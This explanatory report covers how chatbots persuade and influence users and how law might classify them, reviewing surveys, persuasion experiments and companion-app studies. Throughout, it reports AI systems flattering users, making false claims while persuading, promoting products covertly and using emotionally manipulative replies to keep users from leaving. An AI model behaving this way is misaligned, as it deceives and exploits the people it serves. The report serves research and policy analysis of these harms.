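# How to classify and oversee chatbots that influence what people believe and decide

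## What are these products, and what does classifying them decide?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with its user in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of the input it receives. People use chatbots to look things up, write, study, talk about personal problems and decide what to do about them, and these conversations may change their beliefs, feelings or plans. Legislators wrote most of the laws that could apply to this influence before current chatbots existed, to cover advertisements, search engines, medical devices, teachers and defective goods. Governments now have to decide which of those laws cover chatbots, and whether some chatbots need a category of their own.

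### Three kinds of product

A companion chatbot simulates a continuing personal relationship with its user. Replika, on the market since 2017, is one of the oldest. Its users build their own AI friend or partner and can chat with it at any hour, according to MindSite News' *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026). The current version adds voice, a 3D avatar and video calls. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes companions from assistants, whose sessions close once the user has an answer. A companion keeps what the user said for next time.

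An educational chatbot teaches, tutors or assesses learners. Its declared aim is to influence them, so a tutor that leaves its pupils' beliefs unchanged has failed. Khanmigo, the tutor of the American non-profit Khan Academy, is built into the organisation's practice problems and has access to the one a student is working on. *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, by Khan Academy's founder, Khan, explains that the tutor prompts students to explain their reasoning and does not give them the answer. Khan also concedes that the first version changed student learning less than many at Khan Academy had hoped.

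General assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, serve many purposes, and the user chooses which. A 15-year-old in Texas, interviewed for NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), uses chatbots to write practice questions. Before a chemistry test, he also kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

### How many people use them

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% use them daily. The most common purpose was searching for information, at 42%. One adult in ten had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 4% had used one for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five say they get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Only 3%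 of adults used Character.AI, a large platform for chatting with invented characters, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Pew did not ask about every companion app, but the gap suggests that much of the emotional use takes place on general assistants.

Providers' own counts need more care. OpenAI reports more than a billion weekly users of ChatGPT. Replika advertises more than 42 million users without saying over what period. Character.AI shows how far such totals can mislead. Its chief executive gave a sworn account of the business to a bankruptcy court in October 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had about 12 million monthly users, while another of its filings counted some 163 million current and past users. Khan Academy counts interactions instead. Its *Learning in the Open* reports an average of 269,000 with Khanmigo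 each weekday, though only about 15% of students with access engage with it.

Minors use chatbots more than adults do. Courthouse News reported that in a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), based on a survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, found that 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 and 36% of nine-year-olds had also done so, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13.

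Estimates of how many minors use chatbots as companions are much less certain, because they depend on what the survey asks. Pew Research Center found that 16% of teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 and found that nearly two-thirds use chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The boy with the chemistry test would fall into that group. American Action Forum's *AI Companions* cites a 2025 finding that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% called themselves regular users.

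### How a chatbot comes to influence its user

After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text, and the continuation may be rude or irrelevant. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) described the method that turned such models into usable assistants. People ranked several replies to the same prompt. A second model learned from the rankings to score replies so that the gap between two scores predicts how likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring one. The researchers then adjusted the first model so that its replies scored higher. Developers have since added other training signals, including grades from AI models and tasks with checkable answers.

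Raters judge a reply when they read it, before anyone knows how the advice turned out. Agreement and warmth make a good impression, so training on ratings can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT markedly more flattering. The update had, among other changes, added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

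The provider gives the trained model a persona, largely through a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the software places before every conversation and that users seldom see. The same model can become a patient tutor under one prompt and a devoted boyfriend under another. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes how companion apps combine such prompts with retraining to keep a character consistent, then add expressions of affection, avatars and messages that the app initiates. General assistants have thinner personas, though many also write in the first person. Psychological research that the paper reviews suggests that interactive language and a recognisable social role are enough to trigger social responses to a machine. Users typically know that no person is there but still become attached.

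Memory lets a chatbot continue an exchange from one day to the next. In the usual design, the model keeps nothing when a chat ends; the app stores facts or summaries and supplies the relevant ones with a later message. A user who mentioned her father's illness in March need not explain it again in June. Personalisation uses the same stored information to fit tone, subject and advice to the individual. It serves teaching as well as companionship. Khan Academy, for example, is now giving Khanmigo information about which skills a student has mastered. The provider also builds up an intimate record, which it may one day want to sell. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported that the bankrupt company had put the chats of 2.1 million minors up for auction, scheduled for December 1. Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI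 Company Selling Kids' Data*, reported that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected.

Unlike a friend or a teacher, a chatbot is available at any hour, doesn't get bored and has no other people to see. This gives it more chances to influence a user, some of them when the user has nobody else to ask. American Action Forum reports that 17% of the teenagers in its 2025 figures named constant availability as a reason for using companion chatbots. Fraser and colleagues note that people often start with a practical task and only later come to rely on the relationship.

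Providers have a financial interest in users' attachment and time on the app, because attached users are more likely to renew their subscriptions and longer sessions have room for more advertisements. Character.AI took about $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising in August 2026, and its active users spent an average of 120 minutes a day on the app. But longer use also raises a provider's costs, since every reply uses computing power. Computing made up 45% of Character.AI's costs, and the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it sought bankruptcy protection. Its platform will close if no buyer offers to keep it running, according to the Character.AI Team's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

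Advertising in ChatGPT reached an annual rate of $1 billion within 200 days of its launch. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the system chooses ads based on the current conversation and, in some countries and under some settings, the user's wider history with ChatGPT. OpenAI labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers and says they don't influence the answers. Even if they never do, advertisers can still reach people while they are making up their minds, which is the advantage OpenAI describes to advertisers.

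### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and coercion

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot at midnight that her manager has humiliated her again, and asks whether she should quit.

Persuasion is changing a person's belief or choice by any communication, including honest argument. If a woman asks a chatbot whether to quit her job, it might ask about her savings and notice period, then recommend that she stay until she has another offer, and give reasons. She can check the reasons and reject them. The advice may be forceful or wrong and still be no worse than persuasion.

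The reply becomes deceptive when it leads her to a false belief. It might invent a statistic that most people who resign find better-paid work within a month, or a companion persona might claim that it once walked out of a job itself. In everyday use, "deception" implies intent. Intent is hard to establish in a language model, so where a law requires it, liability must depend on the intent of the people who built or deployed the product. Under a law against misleading statements, liability can depend instead on what the woman was likely to believe.

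Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. A chatbot can manipulate someone using only true statements. For example, suppose a user once said she dreads ending up like her mother, who spent thirty years in a job she hated. The app stores the remark, and the chatbot brings up her mother when she begins to waver over a decision.

Coercion uses a threat to leave someone no acceptable alternative to giving in. A chatbot rarely has anything to threaten people with. The closest case is a companion persona that says it will end a two-year relationship unless the user resigns from her job. Whether that is coercion depends on how much she has come to rely on the persona.

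Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but disagree about what makes them manipulative. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making without that person understanding what is happening. Critics reply that a guilt trip can seem manipulative even when its victim sees it clearly. Robert Noggle's account in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) covers this case. He holds that a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from the standards the manipulator thinks they should meet, for example by provoking more guilt than the manipulator believes is warranted. Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) requires neither secrecy nor bad intent. It defines manipulation as careless influence, in which someone chooses a method because it works, regardless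 of whether it shows the other person good reasons.

The accounts disagree about the most common case, plain sycophancy. The woman is angry, and the chatbot tells her that she deserves better and should resign, because its training favoured replies of that kind. On the hidden-influence account, whether this is manipulation depends largely on whether she realises that the system tends to agree with users. Noggle's account requires someone who meant to lead her astray, and there may be no such person. Klenk's account easily covers the case, but it also covers much ordinary advertising and charm, which makes it a doubtful basis for a prohibition.

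The choice affects which remedies would work and what evidence a regulator needs. If the wrong is secrecy, a clear notice could fix it, but a notice does little about an attachment that people form knowingly. The first account requires evidence of what the user understood, and the second requires evidence of what the developers intended. The third requires evidence of what the provider optimised for and whether it checked the quality of the advice.

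### What a legal class decides

A legal class is a category that carries legal consequences, the first being which authority can act. In the United States, a chatbot that its provider markets as a treatment for depression may be a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration regulates. If the provider markets the same model as entertainment, the likely authorities are the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, and the state attorneys general. Australia has placed companion chatbots under an online safety code that its eSafety Commissioner administers.

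A product's class also determines what its provider must do and when. Medical devices that pose more than a low risk generally need the agency's permission before sale, and their makers must report deaths and serious injuries afterwards. An ordinary consumer app needs no permission, and the authorities step in after something has gone wrong. Fraser and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as initially leaving companion chatbots in a low-risk group with little more than a duty of transparency. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), the first chatbot laws in New York and California mainly required providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to follow basic safety protocols, such as referring suicidal users to a crisis line.

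Classification also affects who must prove what. A company seeking approval for a high-risk medical device has to show that it is safe and effective. In a negligence suit, the injured user must show that the provider failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. If the law treats the chatbot as a product, the user can often win by proving that a defect caused the harm, without proving carelessness. If it treats the output as protected speech, the First Amendment may defeat the claim. Character.AI raised that defence after the mother of a teenager who had died by suicide sued it in October 2024. According to American Action Forum, the judge declined in May 2025 to hold at that stage that a language model's output is speech, and let most of the claims proceed.

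Penalties vary even within one statute. The AI Act sets fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited manipulative practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for failing to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. Most of the American state bills that the Future of Privacy Forum examined in early 2026 would let attorneys general seek civil penalties. Some would also let individuals sue, and a smaller number would impose criminal penalties.

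### Five possible bases

Lawmakers can sort chatbots by at least five things:

- Intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider states for its product. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress, takes this approach with systems that their makers design or market to simulate companionship.
- Features, such as memory across sessions, a persistent persona or unprompted questions about the user's feelings. New York's definition looks to how the system behaves, California's to what it is capable of.
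- Effects on users, for example changed beliefs, financial loss or emotional dependence, which is reliance on a chatbot for emotional support that the user finds hard to reduce and that harms other parts of life.
- Type of user, above all whether the user is a child. This basis normally requires some form of age assurance, any method of estimating or verifying a user's age.
- Scale. The EU reserves its strictest duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

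## How much do chatbots change what people believe and decide?

Any law that sorts chatbots by their effects on users needs a way to measure those effects. The best measurements are of political opinions. In randomised experiments, talking for about ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them shifts people's opinions by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Researchers know much less about how chatbots affect private decisions, such as whether to leave a job, or how they affect people who use them for their own reasons rather than as paid participants in a study.

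### How to read a persuasion effect

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each person to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to a control conversation about something harmless. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the persuasion group's average final rating minus the control group's.

Suppose both groups start at an average of 50. The persuaded group finishes at 62 and the control group at 52, perhaps because answering the question twice made people think about it. The effect is 62 − 52 = 10 percentage points. The persuaded group's 12-point rise overstates the effect because 2 of those points would have come without the persuasion. A 10-point effect could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 points and the rest didn't move, so it doesn't show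 that 10% of people changed sides.

Some researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the ratings in this example have an SD of 25 points, the effect is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 SD. This lets readers compare studies that used different scales.

### What makes a political chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. On average, the persuasive set-ups moved opinions by 9.4 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than through a 200-word message it had written.

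The researchers randomly assigned the models different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or drawing out the other person's experiences. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Training also made the models more persuasive. The researchers built a second model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model, one that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That matched a far larger version of GPT-4o, yet a law that covered only the biggest models would not apply to the small one.

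The gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. Across all the experiments, automated fact-checking rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot using the most persuasive combination of techniques would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5, while getting nearly 30% of its claims wrong. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

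Personal information added surprisingly little. Giving models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions age, gender and party, raised the effect by 0.43 points on average. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (final version 2025), had suggested a larger effect. In that trial, people debated either another person or GPT-4 online, and some opponents received basic personal details about the participant. With those details, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would move towards its side by roughly 80% compared with a human opponent. Without them, its lead over humans was not statistically significant. The Hackenburg experiments are better evidence of how much a few personal facts add, because they were many times larger and directly compared personalised with unpersonalised chatbots.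 Neither study gave a chatbot months of someone's private conversations, which an assistant with memory may have.

Support for a candidate can be harder to shift than an opinion on a policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. In the 2024 US presidential race, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. In the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. These effects are all large compared with the usual effect of video advertisements. However, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects in a real campaign could differ (Nature Asia, 2025).

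Newer models are also more persuasive than expert humans. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 6.9 for professional canvassers. The AI advantage disappeared when the researchers limited a model to human typing speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Whether participants felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

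The same researchers also let participants give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

### When persuasion makes beliefs more accurate

Factual argument can also correct mistaken beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false. A rule that limited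 how persuasive a chatbot may be would restrict this chatbot as well as harmful ones.

### How long the change lasts

Most of the measured shift in political opinions fades within months, but a small part can remain for most of a year. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues had the longest follow-up of these experiments, and at the end of it a small part of the AI's effect remained, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Corrections of conspiracy beliefs have lasted better, perhaps because the model addressed the specific evidence each person had given. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found no fading, but it tested only about 50 people and stopped after two weeks.

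| Study | What changed | Measured again after | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Moral judgements | 2 weeks | No sign of fading |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions on UK policy | 1 month | 36–42% of the effect |
| Lin and colleagues | Candidate preference | Over 1 month | About a third of the effect |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | No detectable fading |
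| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Charitable giving | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Opinions on UK policy | 5–10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |

### Agreement as influence

In the political experiments, the chatbot had instructions on which side to argue for. A general assistant usually has no such instructions, but it can still affect a decision by siding with the user.

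Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common sycophancy is in chatbots. Eleven models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human respondents did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

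The 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports an experiment in which 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people read a single reply to an imagined conflict, found larger effects. Participants trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more inclined to use that model again. These replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain the harm.

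That comparison was between two chatbots, so it does not show whether someone who consults an ordinary, somewhat flattering assistant ends up worse off than someone who consults nobody. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a comparison with no chatbot. Its 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest, how much to give away and what the stock market would do. They said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or did not, and then chose. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 SD closer together when they talked to the chatbot than when they did not. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen. A second version of the chatbot, instructed to be more sycophantic, eliminated most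 of the convergence but did not push people further apart than having no chat.

Both results can be true, because a chatbot can add facts about investments but has only one side's account of a quarrel. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot made people more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence therefore counts against the general claim that agreeable assistants make decisions more extreme, but it doesn't show that they give sound advice on personal conflicts. Cheng's experiment measured people's intentions and did not track whether they apologised.

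The studies also differ on whether flattery gives a chatbot a commercial advantage. Cheng's participants preferred the sycophantic model to the candid one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which suggests that people like some validation but dislike too much. The two researchers also sent their opening questions to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

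In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had passed the company's own checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the automated evaluations looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update appeared to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the release on April 25, changed the system prompt two days later and began a full rollback on April 28. The company acknowledged that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Neither account estimates how many of them made a different decision because of the update.

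### Hidden promotion, and whether labels help

Salvi has also tested commercial influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. The detection score below is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Readers who noticed no promotion scored zero.

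| How readers chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral terms | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

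The chatbot's sales talk had a large effect on which book people chose, while position made little difference. Subtler promotion had less effect but was harder to notice. Readers could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others did. After the researchers revealed the promotion, the share who wanted to keep the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group. Choosing a free e-book is a low-stakes decision, and people may resist persuasion more when choosing a loan or a medicine. The experiment also tested promotion within the chatbot's answer, whereas OpenAI sells separate, labelled advertisements in ChatGPT.

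There is less evidence from real use. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) found that people with no recent recorded contact with a brand searched for it, or visited its site or a retailer's, after an assistant mentioned it. The data don't include purchases, and something else in the same session may have prompted both the mention and the visit. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that most participants noticed products in a chatbot's answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half overlooked the icon that marked them as sponsored.

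A label that only identifies the speaker as a machine does even less. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policies with a persuasive chatbot built on a 2026 model. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent notice that the content came from an AI, which nearly everyone had realised anyway. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points. These figures are before-and-after changes, with no control group that the chatbot didn't try to persuade, and the researchers picked issues on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive. The comparison between notices is therefore more reliable than the size of the shift.

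People who saw the effective notice learned that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its aim, which would put most people on their guard. A milder statement of the chatbot's purpose might have less effect. The readers in Salvi's study also knew that the chatbot would promote some books, and more than half still chose a promoted book. People may defend an existing opinion more readily than a choice of novel, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

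### Does the effect survive ordinary use?

Sceptics object that these studies pay people to have a conversation they would never have started. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this objection in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general assistant and had 3,160 registered voters in three US states use it for four weeks, so that the voters would get used to it and trust it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

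A single open conversation with the chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion (0.034). On a yes-or-no question about a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted 21% of people towards the side the chatbot argued for, while the covert campaign shifted about 1%, too few to distinguish from chance.

Part of the explanation is that the assistant rarely had an opening to mention basic income. It raised the topic in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the targeted group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. But the people it reached moved little too, by an estimated 0.068 SD. A passing remark exposes people to less persuasion than a sustained argument does, and the sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation,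 compared with 212 in the open conversation. The weekly surveys didn't show the effect building up either. Targeted users also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a provider that argued harder would risk losing customers.

The sceptics are largely right about covert political steering by a provider. Velez and colleagues found a small effect even though they chose an issue on which people's views should be easy to change, and paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, which gave the assistant more chances to influence them than it would normally have. But they changed only the assistant's instructions and did not train it to persuade. They also point out that even an effect this small could matter in a close election.

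The result is weaker evidence about influence on subjects that users raise themselves. Before the main experiment, the same team paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented social media favourably to some of them. Opinions moved by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. When a person asks a chatbot about a quarrel or a resignation, that subject is likewise central to the conversation, so the chatbot has plenty of chances to influence the user, who also wants an answer.

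People who choose to discuss a subject with a chatbot may also be easier or harder to persuade than those whom researchers recruit. Those who raise politics are probably among the most politically engaged, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others did, so regular users were not the most susceptible to flattery. Users who are attached to a companion chatbot could be easier to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants and persuaders were strangers, and that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. None of these experiments recruited people because they already had a relationship with a chatbot.

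### Election advice

NPR reported in October 2026 that people were asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the US midterms. Such conversations are a tiny share of the total. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September, when elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude and requests for a voting recommendation made up 0.01%. On the researchers' own assistant, about 0.7% of conversations during the eight weeks concerned the midterms. These figures count conversations, so they don't show how many voters asked.

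Velez and colleagues note that if a provider covertly tilted its chatbot's political answers, the tilt would have to appear in what the chatbot writes, so independent auditors could ask it the same questions repeatedly and look for a change. The auditors would have more chances to notice a general lean to the left or right than steering on a single issue.

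## What harm can a companion chatbot do?

A companion chatbot can harm people without changing their opinions. It may press users to keep talking or paying, make them emotionally dependent, draw them away from other people, or reinforce delusions and thoughts of self-harm. It may talk to the same person every night for a year, whereas most persuasion experiments last a few minutes and end with a rating scale. Experiments on companion apps show that they can delay people who want to leave, and that a warmer chatbot makes its users more attached. The evidence on isolation comes mainly from surveys, which do not establish the cause, and the evidence on delusions and suicide comes from individual cases. Companions also comfort some people, at least for a while.

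Much of this evidence concerns general assistants, because people use those as companions too. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that a third of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and that 8% did so weekly. Most had used a general assistant, and only 5% had used a dedicated companion app.

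### Pressure to keep talking or paying

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, as they would to a person. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chat records, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations. A farewell shows when a user is about to leave, so an app can respond at that moment.

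The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each of six popular apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye contained emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none, so a companion chatbot can evidently work without manipulative replies.

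Next, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. It replied with either a plain farewell or a line using one of the five most common tactics, chosen at random. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages the user then sent | Seconds the user stayed |
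|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint at something still to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretence of physically holding the user back | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demand for an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

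Some replies combined tactics, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, explained why people kept talking. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to go, and 43% of participants answered the chatbot politely, some assuring it they would come back.

An extra minute and a half is little time to lose in one evening, and these participants had only just started using the companion. The tactics are also commercially risky, because in a further experiment they made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, especially when the language was needy or coercive. Competition may therefore discourage the crudest lines but not hints that the chatbot has more to say, which kept people talking longest.

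The audit recorded the apps' replies but did not establish what caused them. A provider may have trained its model to prolong sessions, or the model may have learned clinging behaviour from fiction. In either case, any company could run the same test on its own product.

There is less evidence about pressure to pay, because the experiments measured time and messages, not spending. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) argues that attachment ties users to a provider much as a circle of friends ties people to a social network. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, some users described mourning a partner, and the company reversed the change. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days of withdrawing it, after users who had become attached to it protested. These reactions suggest that some people might pay a lot to keep a particular companion.

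### Emotional dependence

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it. Someone becoming dependent may want a thing more while enjoying it less. Kirk's team, from Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked for this pattern in people who talked to chatbots that differed in warmth.

The researchers identified a steering vector, which is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a particular behaviour, in this case relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model shows a personality, simulates feelings and takes a personal interest in the user. The researchers made five versions of one open model, from coldest to warmest, by adding or subtracting the vector in different amounts. They randomly assigned each of the 2,028 adults to one version, which the participants talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four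 weeks.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. But people became more attached over the month, feeling increasingly sad when conversations ended. This sadness grew faster with the warm versions, which also left people more interested in finding AI companionship in future. Overall, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person will develop this pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one. When the conversations are also about personal matters, the figure is one for every 11.

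This is good evidence that design affects attachment, because participants received their versions at random. It is weaker evidence of harm. The pattern is not a clinical diagnosis, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. After four weeks, people who had used warm versions did not differ in emotional or social health from those who had used cold ones.

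People became most attached to moderately warm chatbots, and less attached to ones that gushed or claimed to have lived a human life. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the level that produced the most attachment, and models had been getting warmer each year. A rule aimed only at extravagant declarations of love would therefore miss the designs that produced the most attachment.

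Dependence also varies with how much people use a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Among people who spent the same amount of time, voice users ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage faded with heavier use. With every version, those who used ChatGPT longest each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. Most participants were far from dependent. Their average dependence score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and they used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day.

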